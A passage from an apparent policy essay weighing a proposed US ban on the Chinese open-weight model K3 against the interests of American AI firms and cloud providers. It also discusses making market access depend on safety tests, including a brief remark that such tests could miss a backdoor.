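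Anthropic and OpenAI would gain most directly from a ban, because K3 competes with their expensive models and both plan to go public. The New York Times reported that the two companies had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI developers or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. But OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in Axios that he had not discussed banning Chinese models with the administration. These accounts may be compatible, because a company can lobby for tougher action on chips and distillation, which would hurt Moonshot, without asking for a ban on open weights.

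The clouds' interests are more mixed. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), and Google also owns a large stake. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. All three might therefore profit if a ban sent K3's customers back to American developers. Yet all three signed the letter. They sell computing whichever model a customer chooses, and a cheap alternative gives them more leverage when they negotiate with Anthropic or OpenAI. If a customer switched to K3, Amazon would earn revenue from the computing but lose some of the value of its Anthropic shares.

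These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right. Amodei's argument against a ban is more credible because a ban would probably help his company, although he supports other measures that would hurt the same competitors.

### Safety tests as a condition of sale

Some opponents of a ban would allow Chinese models into the American market only if they passed the same safety tests as American ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, before and after release. China already screens foreign and domestic models before developers may offer them to the public, so it would have little basis for calling this unfair. The article would leave the accusations of copying to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, copyrights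 or trade secrets. Anthropic would have to present its evidence there, and Moonshot could respond. Neither step is required when the government compiles a blacklist from secret records.

Requiring models to pass security tests would be better than a ban based on nationality, because it addresses what a model can do. But the government would enforce the requirement mainly through cloud providers. If K3 failed a test, the government could make Amazon stop selling it, while people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The tests could also miss a backdoor.

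The tests would also need to match the purpose of the rule. K3's weak safeguards could make it fail a strict hacking test, which would remove it from Bedrock. Its removal would hinder criminals slightly, but a hospital using K3 to summarise records would lose it over a weakness that has little to do with the hospital's own safety. A cloud provider that filtered out requests for attacks could reasonably ask the government to test the whole service instead of the model's weights alone.
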